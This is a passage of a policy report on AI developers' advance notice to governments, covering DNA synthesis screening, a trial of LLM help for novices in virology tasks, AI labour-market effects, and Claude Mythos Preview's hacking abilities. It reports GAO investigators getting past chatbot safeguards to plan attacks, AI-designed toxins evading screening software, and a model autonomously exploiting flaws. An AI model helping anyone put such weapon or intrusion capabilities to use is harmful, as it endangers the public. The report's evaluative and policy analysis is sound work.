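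Disease surveillance was weak for reasons unrelated to AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) says existing monitoring systems failed during the Covid-19 pandemic and discusses who should pay for and run a better one. Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser, so she had heard the warnings while working in the White House.

The new laboratory rules deal with AI only lightly. President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy on risky pathogen research. The new policy was about ten months late. It stops federal funding for such work but doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern" is involved. According to Nextgov/FCW's *White House's new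 high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. That is a modest step three years after Amodei's testimony, though laboratory inspectors would probably struggle to police computational research. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion.

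### DNA screening from 2002 to the missed deadline

Concern about synthetic DNA is much older than ChatGPT. Scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and in 2006 somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not vetted the order properly. A federal advisory board recommended that year that the government focus on the ordering of synthetic DNA. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the whole history as a series of reactive steps.

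Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, 97 days after Amodei's testimony. It required developers to report on their models and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework for DNA screening. OSTP published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April, the first working day after the deadline, and said in its announcement that the framework would help manage the risks of AI.

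Amodei should not be credited with this, because the health department had been revising its guidance since 2020 and published the new version 17 days before Biden's order. But the White House put DNA screening into an order about AI, so the people drafting it had evidently heard the warnings about AI.

The framework relied on federal research funding. Researchers who received it could buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that met the screening standards. Federally funded researchers and institutions make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages OSTP planned. From 26 April 2025, companies would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic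 code. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50, and companies would have to look for a wider range of harmful sequences.

This timetable was good for a government working from a general warning. The first stage would have been in force three months before the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, and the second about three months after the latest date.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order after taking office in January 2025. The framework was a separate document, but Mehta and Hopkins write that the revocation cast doubt on its standing. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

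The two administrations had similar goals. Biden's OSTP had asked for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and Trump's order used the same words in the passage that Rutgers University quoted to its researchers. Trump's order also called for stronger enforcement and for ways to cover research that receives no federal funding.

OSTP missed its 90-day deadline of 3 August 2025. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, still couldn't determine whether anyone had revised the framework, according to the website Legis1. In September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department page, still said an update would follow once the new version was available. The White House issued the revised framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

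A lack of warnings can't explain the delay. Anthropic announced its stricter safeguards 73 days before the deadline for the new framework, and OpenAI published its statement 46 days before it. The administration's own AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens.

The White House doesn't seem to have publicly explained the delay. Mehta and Hopkins point to cuts in staff and budgets that stalled biosecurity work at the health department. The new policy was also more ambitious, and it takes longer to design a system of government checks than to let companies vouch for themselves. It's unclear how much of the delay either factor explains.

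### The new policy and the bills in Congress

Under the November policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers on a government list. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or services that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST's verification replaces a system that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements.

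In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI also welcomes the policy's rules on benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

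The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Biden's framework would have brought in the 50-nucleotide minimum in October 2026, so starting again delayed that minimum by about a year. The new policy adds checks by NIST and real penalties, which may justify the delay if NIST can do the work. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a great deal to do in very little time.

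Other experts had objections too. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some key wording vague. Gronvall pointed out that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States or to the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that, in the longer term, software relying on lists of known threats will probably miss some that AI has designed.

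The policy's biggest gap is customers without federal funding. A supplier that has only such customers can ignore the policy, and one that serves both kinds has to screen only the federally funded ones. Trump's May 2025 order had aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. The November policy only "encourages" this. NTI argues that Congress has to close the gap, and major American DNA companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market. They have a commercial reason to support one, because suppliers that skip screening can undercut them.

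Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced such a bill in January 2026. It would require every company selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and tests in which people try to get dangerous orders through, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. On 3 June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for compulsory screening (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Amodei was now asking Congress for a biological safeguard he had left out of his testimony almost three years earlier.

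As of December 2026, the Senate bill and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, are both still pending. They will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. NTI already wants the next Congress to pass a combined bill that would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, private customers might not face those rules until early 2028, four and a half years after Amodei's testimony.

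Governments elsewhere have not done much better. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect the EU to adopt it before 2027. A New Zealand bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Coverage today is presumably well below that.

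### How much the models helped novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on the size of the risk. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received training only in safety and, before the researchers split them into groups, in how to use AI models.

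The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the results reflect what they could do rather than what the companies normally allow.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
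| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, was no significant difference between the groups. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

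Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the other group, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

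This result is consistent with Anthropic's decision of May 2025. Anthropic had said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave novices significant help, and a range that extends to 2.62 doesn't rule it out either. The trial took place at the very start of the period in Amodei's forecast. It suggests that the more alarming version of the forecast, in which models could fill in every gap, had not come true for novices by summer 2025, but it can't show whether it came true in the following year.

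Anthropic's judgements became more serious as its models improved. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known types of weapon and a higher one for help with new types. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

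### Whether the delay was reasonable

The trial can't explain why OSTP missed its deadline, because Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, more than six months after the deadline. In August 2025, officials had warnings from two leading developers and no large experiment to weigh against them. In hindsight, the first few months of delay probably did little to help a novice with a chatbot, but that was luck and doesn't make the decision a good one.

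The result is a weaker argument for waiting because officials can't introduce screening quickly once the danger is clear. At the pace of the current policy, a government that started only after Anthropic's September 2026 judgement would not have full screening until February 2029. The null result also provides no evidence about trained biologists or people who don't use AI. The smallpox order of 2006 was a reason for screening long before anyone could ask a chatbot for help.

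The companies' own safeguards may not be enough in the meantime. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks (Dille 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). A plan that looks good on paper is not a weapon, as the novices in the laboratory discovered, but the GAO's finding is a reason to guard the physical materials as well.

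### What more notice would have added

More notice of Opus 4 would have sped up the screening policy very little. The current policy will have taken 18 months to write and 11 to bring in. If Anthropic had told the White House about the model in February 2025, three months before launch, and officials had started that day and worked at the same pace, they would have finished in July 2027 instead of October. They would also have had to see the notice as a reason to start, when they were busy dismantling the previous president's AI policy. If the government had started the same work on the day of Amodei's testimony, full screening would have been in place by the end of 2025, in the middle of the period he warned about.

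Specific notice is more useful to the people who maintain the screening software. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed versions of known toxins could get past this software. They told the US government and the software's makers first, and the makers fixed much of the problem before the paper was published. The fix required no new law or change by laboratories, and a small group could work on it in confidence. A developer that discovers a similar weakness while testing a new model could warn the government and the makers in the same way.

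Washington came close to ignoring the warnings about DNA before 2022, but it has acted more often since. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. Their count is generous, since it includes letters and bills that never became law, but the change is real. A federal board had identified the problem in 2006, but the government did not attach any condition to its research money until 2024.

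After 2023, different obstacles held up different parts of the work. The change of president delayed the 50-nucleotide rule by about a year, even though both administrations wanted it. A president can attach conditions to federal grants, but covering private customers requires Congress, which has been passing very few bills. NIST is short of money. A developer with a worrying new model could help with the last two problems by telling lawmakers about it. The chief executives of four leading AI companies tried to do this publicly by signing the June 2026 letter, but six months later neither bill had passed.

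## Labour: why knowing about a model does not say when jobs will change

Advance notice of a model is less useful to a labour ministry than to a school or a maker of DNA-screening software. Pupils can use a new chatbot for homework the evening it launches, but a model changes employment only through employers' decisions, which may take years. The developer doesn't know what employers will decide, so it can't tell the government.

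### From capability to employment

Suppose an insurance company employs clerks to write letters to customers. A new model can write these letters well, and its developer could tell a government so before launch. The insurer then has to decide whether to adopt the model, which would mean paying for it, connecting it to customer records and getting legal approval. If it does, managers have to reorganise the work, perhaps by having clerks check drafts and spend more time on the phone. The company finds out how many clerks it needs and what to pay them only after that. It might stop hiring, or it might use the time saved to answer complaints it used to ignore.

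Four years after ChatGPT's launch, 25.0% of American workplaces used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Adoption was uneven. The share was above 60% in computing and publishing, while growth had slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Businesses had also underestimated their own adoption, which was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had forecast six months earlier. An AI company is unlikely to know their plans better than they do.

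Work can also change a lot without anyone losing a job. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI have switched activities within the same job noticeably more than other workers.

The timing of job cuts may depend more on the state of the economy than on advances in AI. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If the pattern holds, many of the office workers whom AI can replace will keep their jobs until the next recession, and AI developers cannot tell governments when that will come.

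Once people are using a model, its developer learns something about how widely it is adopted and for what tasks. Anthropic publishes an index of the work people bring to Claude, which separates requests to take over a task from requests to help with it. A labour ministry could use such data, but they don't exist before launch.

### Two forecasts from developers

Days after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* how much American work language models could speed up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They used a database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and called a task "exposed" if a model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters, and separately an early version of GPT-4, judged whether a chatbot alone could save that much time, whether it would take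 extra software built around the model, or whether neither would be enough.

| What counts as exposed | Average share of an occupation's tasks, human ratings | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a chatbot alone could speed up | 14% | 14% |
| Those tasks, plus those needing extra software at half weight | 30% | 34% |
| Those tasks, plus those needing extra software at full weight | 46% | 55% |

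With the half weighting, about 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The results varied widely with the weighting. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the chatbot alone, but up to 49% did when the raters also counted software and related tools that others might build. The result therefore depended much more on what other companies would make and sell than on GPT-4 itself.

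Exposure also includes both helping workers and replacing them. If a model halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract, the firm might hire fewer lawyers or take on twice as many contracts. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their raters knew language models well but came from few occupations, and that some results were odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers. They did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology.

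OpenAI had held GPT-4 privately for seven months by then, so it could have sent labour ministries a list like this in autumn 2022. The ministries would have learned that well-paid office work was more exposed than manual work, with jobs involving programming and writing especially exposed. That would have been a good guide to which occupations to watch, but they would not have known whether to expect changes in 2023 or 2033.

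In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting, and said companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. His range runs from May 2026 to May 2030, four times as wide as the one-year range in his biosecurity forecast. Because he said "could", the forecast would not strictly be wrong even if these losses had not happened by May 2030.

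Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 six days before Axios published the interview, so Amodei knew as well as anyone what the newest models could do. It's less clear that he would know how fast law firms reorganise. A prediction that AI will replace office staff also advertises Anthropic's product, but he was asking for more public concern, which makes a sales motive less likely.

Anthropic's economists have been more cautious than Amodei. He repeated his warning in an essay in January 2026, but that July the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. The statements are compatible, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei the next few years. But an official looking to Anthropic for guidance would have had to choose which statement to plan around.

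### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the exposure ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* and compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

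Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from dismissing more, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

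Brynjolfsson and his coauthors present these figures as early signs, not as proof that AI is the cause. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. But the gap persists when technology companies are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

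Studies of the whole labour market found much smaller effects. A team writing for Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale University measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and described a largely stable labour market. According to TechRepublic's *Study*, the team added that this was unsurprising because new technology has usually taken decades to disrupt workplaces. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but did find a 14% relative decline in hiring that was barely statistically significant. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 employees and 7,000 firms and found no significant effect on wages or hours, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026).

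These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers under 26 are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their hiring hardly changes the overall mix of occupations. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead doesn't count as unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses. In their data, employment grew from November 2022 to June 2026 by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

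Slower hiring also appears in federal data. Ahn and Carollo found that the rates at which people find jobs and switch employers fell more among workers highly exposed to AI than among others. It is still unclear whether AI is the reason. A second Brookings article notes that exposed occupations also differ in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home. It adds that results can depend on which measure of AI researchers use.

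### Layoffs and the unemployment rate

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As Lichtenberg explains, the count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, although the payroll data suggest that reduced hiring is the main effect so far. Using a separate model, the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

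Companies' statements are also an unreliable basis for counting jobs lost to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, recorded 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. This 97% fall did not reflect a decline in what AI models could do. The number jumped again in November, bringing the total for the year to 142,393, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

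New York State asked employers a similar question and got a very different answer. Since March 2025, companies filing notice of a mass layoff there have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. National Law Review reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box. Companies may like to tell investors that AI lets them cut staff, but they gain nothing by telling a labour department. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two sources, and neither is reliable enough to plan a programme on.

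American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, 18 months after Amodei's forecast and six months into the period it covered. The rate had fallen by a tenth of a point from October even though employers shed 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, who had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment was still far below the forecast's 10%, but the forecast has three and a half years left to run.

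### How long labour measures take

In the lead-time test, S is the delay between a model's launch and serious effects. For jobs, S could be anywhere from a few months to ten years, and it differs between a 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old accountant. A developer can give months of notice, which is little compared with that uncertainty.

| Measure | Time it takes | Can officials prepare it without knowing the date? |
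|---|---|---|
| A question about AI on layoff notices | 2 months in New York, from the governor's instruction to the new form | Yes |
| New statistics on how workers move between jobs | 18 months from enactment, under a bill in the US Senate | Yes |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Automatic at a set unemployment rate, once a law exists | Yes |
| Retraining | From 3 months to 4 years or more, depending on the new occupation | Only in part |

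Advance notice of a model would matter little for labour statistics. Suppose OpenAI had told the US government about GPT-4 seven months before launch, and officials had begun work on the new series that day. If serious effects began at launch, the first figures would still have come 11 months after them. If the effects began in August 2025, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap among young workers, officials could have started work on launch day and had figures 11 months before the effects began. The notice would have determined whether the figures were ready in time only if the effects began between 11 and 18 months after launch.

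Retraining is much harder to prepare in advance, because somebody has to choose the new occupation. Eloundou and colleagues grouped jobs by the preparation they require. In jobs that take about three months to learn, nobody had more than half their tasks exposed, but the median worker earned about $30,000 a year. In jobs that take four years or more, the median worker earned about $81,000, and 26% of workers were in highly exposed jobs. An office worker who loses a job can therefore usually move into safe work quickly or keep a similar salary, but not both. A government can reserve college places and agree on who pays before it knows when jobs will change. If it also picks the courses early, it may pick badly. For example, a 2023 programme to teach redundant clerks to code would have trained them for some of the most exposed work.

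Unemployment insurance can respond to job losses without a forecast if the law contains a trigger. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would pay benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The longer benefits would start automatically if Amodei is right and would cost very little if he is wrong. The bill would also cover more kinds of workers.

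A trigger based on the unemployment rate would miss the effect that researchers have found. People who have never been hired usually can't claim benefits, and people who give up looking lower the rate. Such a trigger would do more for older displaced workers. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes displaced workers whose job searches take about five weeks longer, with the worst effects on those aged 35 and over. A higher weekly payment or a lower trigger might help them more than a threshold that unemployment may never reach.

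Notice from employers is more useful to labour ministries than notice from AI companies, because a layoff notice gives the employer, the number of jobs and the date, which a developer's letter can't. California requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. That is long enough for a local office to arrange help with job applications, but not to train anyone for a new profession. Layoff notices also don't cover jobs that firms decide not to fill.

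### What governments enacted and left undone

The states moved first, mainly by adding questions about AI to layoff notices they already collected. After New York changed its form, Connecticut passed a law requiring employers, from 1 October 2026, to say whether a mass layoff results from AI or another technological change (Scace 2026, *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*). California's governor signed a similar law on 30 September. It does not change the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. These laws were quick and easy to pass, but the boxes left empty on New York's form suggest that asking employers may not be enough to get honest answers.

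More ambitious state proposals have had less success. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* found that most bills would only study the problem. One exception, in New Jersey, would require 90 days' notice before an employer lays off 25 or more people because of AI, and give those workers another 26 weeks of benefits. New York's legislature passed a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it in late August 2026.

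In Congress, senators from both parties agreed that the government lacks basic facts. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025. It would authorise $18 million for 2026–2030 and give the Census Bureau 18 months to publish its first quarterly figures on how workers move between jobs, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. The bill would also let AI developers and employers share anonymous data on how people use AI at work, and would require employers to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs. It did not reach a subcommittee hearing until the end of July 2026.

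At that hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said the evidence on young workers suggested that firms were hiring less, not laying people off, and that part of this trend might have begun before the main generative AI models appeared. She wanted the government to link businesses' answers about AI to data on their hiring and wages, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Justin Heck, of the advocacy group Opportunity@Work, worried that firms would automate the demanding work through which junior staff learn to become managers. If he is right, there would be a shortage of experienced people years later that layoff counts would not have predicted.

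Two other Senate bills cover similar ground. The *Workforce Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), from April, would rely on companies to disclose workforce data voluntarily. The AI DATA Act, from June, would give several labour surveys a firm legal basis. Senator Kelly's office (2026) warned that some of these surveys lack explicit legal authorisation and that federal statistics were not designed to measure AI's effects on work.

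### Early alarm or early data

The November figures support a case against raising the alarm early. A government that planned in May 2025 for the earliest date in Amodei's range would have spent the following year preparing for unemployment of 10% or more. It would have paid for retraining and benefit offices that hardly anyone needed, and it might also have chosen the wrong occupations. Goldman estimates that construction work connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would suggest. Exposure ratings could not have predicted those jobs, because they measure what models can do, not the demand for buildings to run them in. The jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, so retraining thousands of clerks as data-centre electricians could be another mistake.

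But this is an argument against spending heavily on one forecast, not against collecting data. The PREPARE Act's $18 million is about $87 for each layoff on Goldman's list. Without such data collection, the public debate has relied on a private company's payroll records, OpenAI's exposure ratings and Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude. All three are valuable, but OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the answer, and any of the three companies could stop sharing its data.

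Late data collection also leaves gaps that more funding can't fill. The Census Bureau widened its survey question on AI in November 2025 to cover use in any business function, so its newer figures are not directly comparable with those from the first three years after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers can't go back to 2022 to ask firms which tasks their junior staff did, or reliably find out which firms adopted AI first. Better surveys would have given them a baseline and a way to check whether the gap in ADP's data exists across the country. Those surveys would not have settled whether AI caused the fall in hiring, because firms that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways.

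Congress could have ordered figures on workers' moves without a secret briefing. Under the PREPARE Act's timetable, an order made when *GPTs are GPTs* came out in March 2023 would have produced the first figures by September 2024, eight months before Amodei's interview. If the next Congress passes the same bill in January 2027, the first figures will be due by July 2028, about halfway through the period Amodei warned about.

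## Cybersecurity: Claude Mythos Preview and the governments told before and after, April to June 2026

A developer can tell a cybersecurity agency far more than it can tell a labour ministry, because it can test whether a model can break into computers. The agency can also start protecting networks without waiting for employers to make decisions. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into computers. Anthropic briefed parts of the American government before launch and gave some of the agencies access to the model. Most of the European Union's cyber authorities had only the public announcement. These differences give a better chance than usual to see how much advance notice helps, although nobody assigned the agencies at random.

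### What was new about Mythos Preview

Most software contains mistakes that an attacker could use to crash a machine, read private data or take control. The attacker must be able to find such a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the software's makers don't yet know about it and so have had zero days to fix it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times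 without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the parts of an attack and then assemble those parts into a complete one. The company therefore offered the model only to defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to search their own software and open-source code for flaws.

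The most detailed official measurements came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took it over in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access.

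Those first tests also understated the model's abilities. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version, which the institute received later, took over the same network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had finished. Epoch AI explains that the weaker version was an early one and that Glasswing's partners had the stronger one from 7 April. The government had early access, but it was testing a weaker model than the one private companies were using.

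Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them about writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

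Two other results support the doubt. The security firm AISLE showed that small, free models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that this was an easier task, because AISLE had given the models the right pieces of code. Mythos Preview also found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that experts and other AI tools had already checked heavily. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in searching for flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. If so, an agency without access to it could still have done a good deal of the searching with models already on sale.

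### The signals before April

Cyber agencies had plenty of general warnings. On 10 December 2025, four months before the announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said the company was planning as though each new model could reach "High" on its cyber risk scale. A model at that level could write working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or give real help with a stealthy break-in at a company or factory. The scores of OpenAI's models on one set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High. That same week Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could find unknown flaws in software already in use.

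UK AISI also tracks how long a hacking task a model can complete reliably, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview then beat both trends. It completed the longest tasks in the set every time, so the institute could no longer tell where the model's limit was. The February estimate was internal, and the institute did not describe it publicly until May.

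Anthropic then revealed Claude Mythos to the public by accident. On 26 March a reporter at Fortune learned that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, where anyone could search them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that, according to the draft, training was complete, the model was far ahead of any other in hacking, and Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing such a model.

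From that evening, 12 days before the launch, any government could know the model's name, its most worrying ability and roughly how Anthropic meant to release it. The public didn't have the list of flaws, the test results or the model.

### Who was told, and who got access

The American government learned of the model even earlier, though the date is uncertain. Heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company had briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities before any external release. On 29 March, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Nolan, writing on 10 April, dated the first warnings to at least a month earlier.

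Many Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If officials heard about it before anyone outside the company had access, as the spokesperson's wording suggests, they must have heard by about mid-March. The lead time was therefore likely three or four weeks, though the minimum consistent with the Axios report is nine days.

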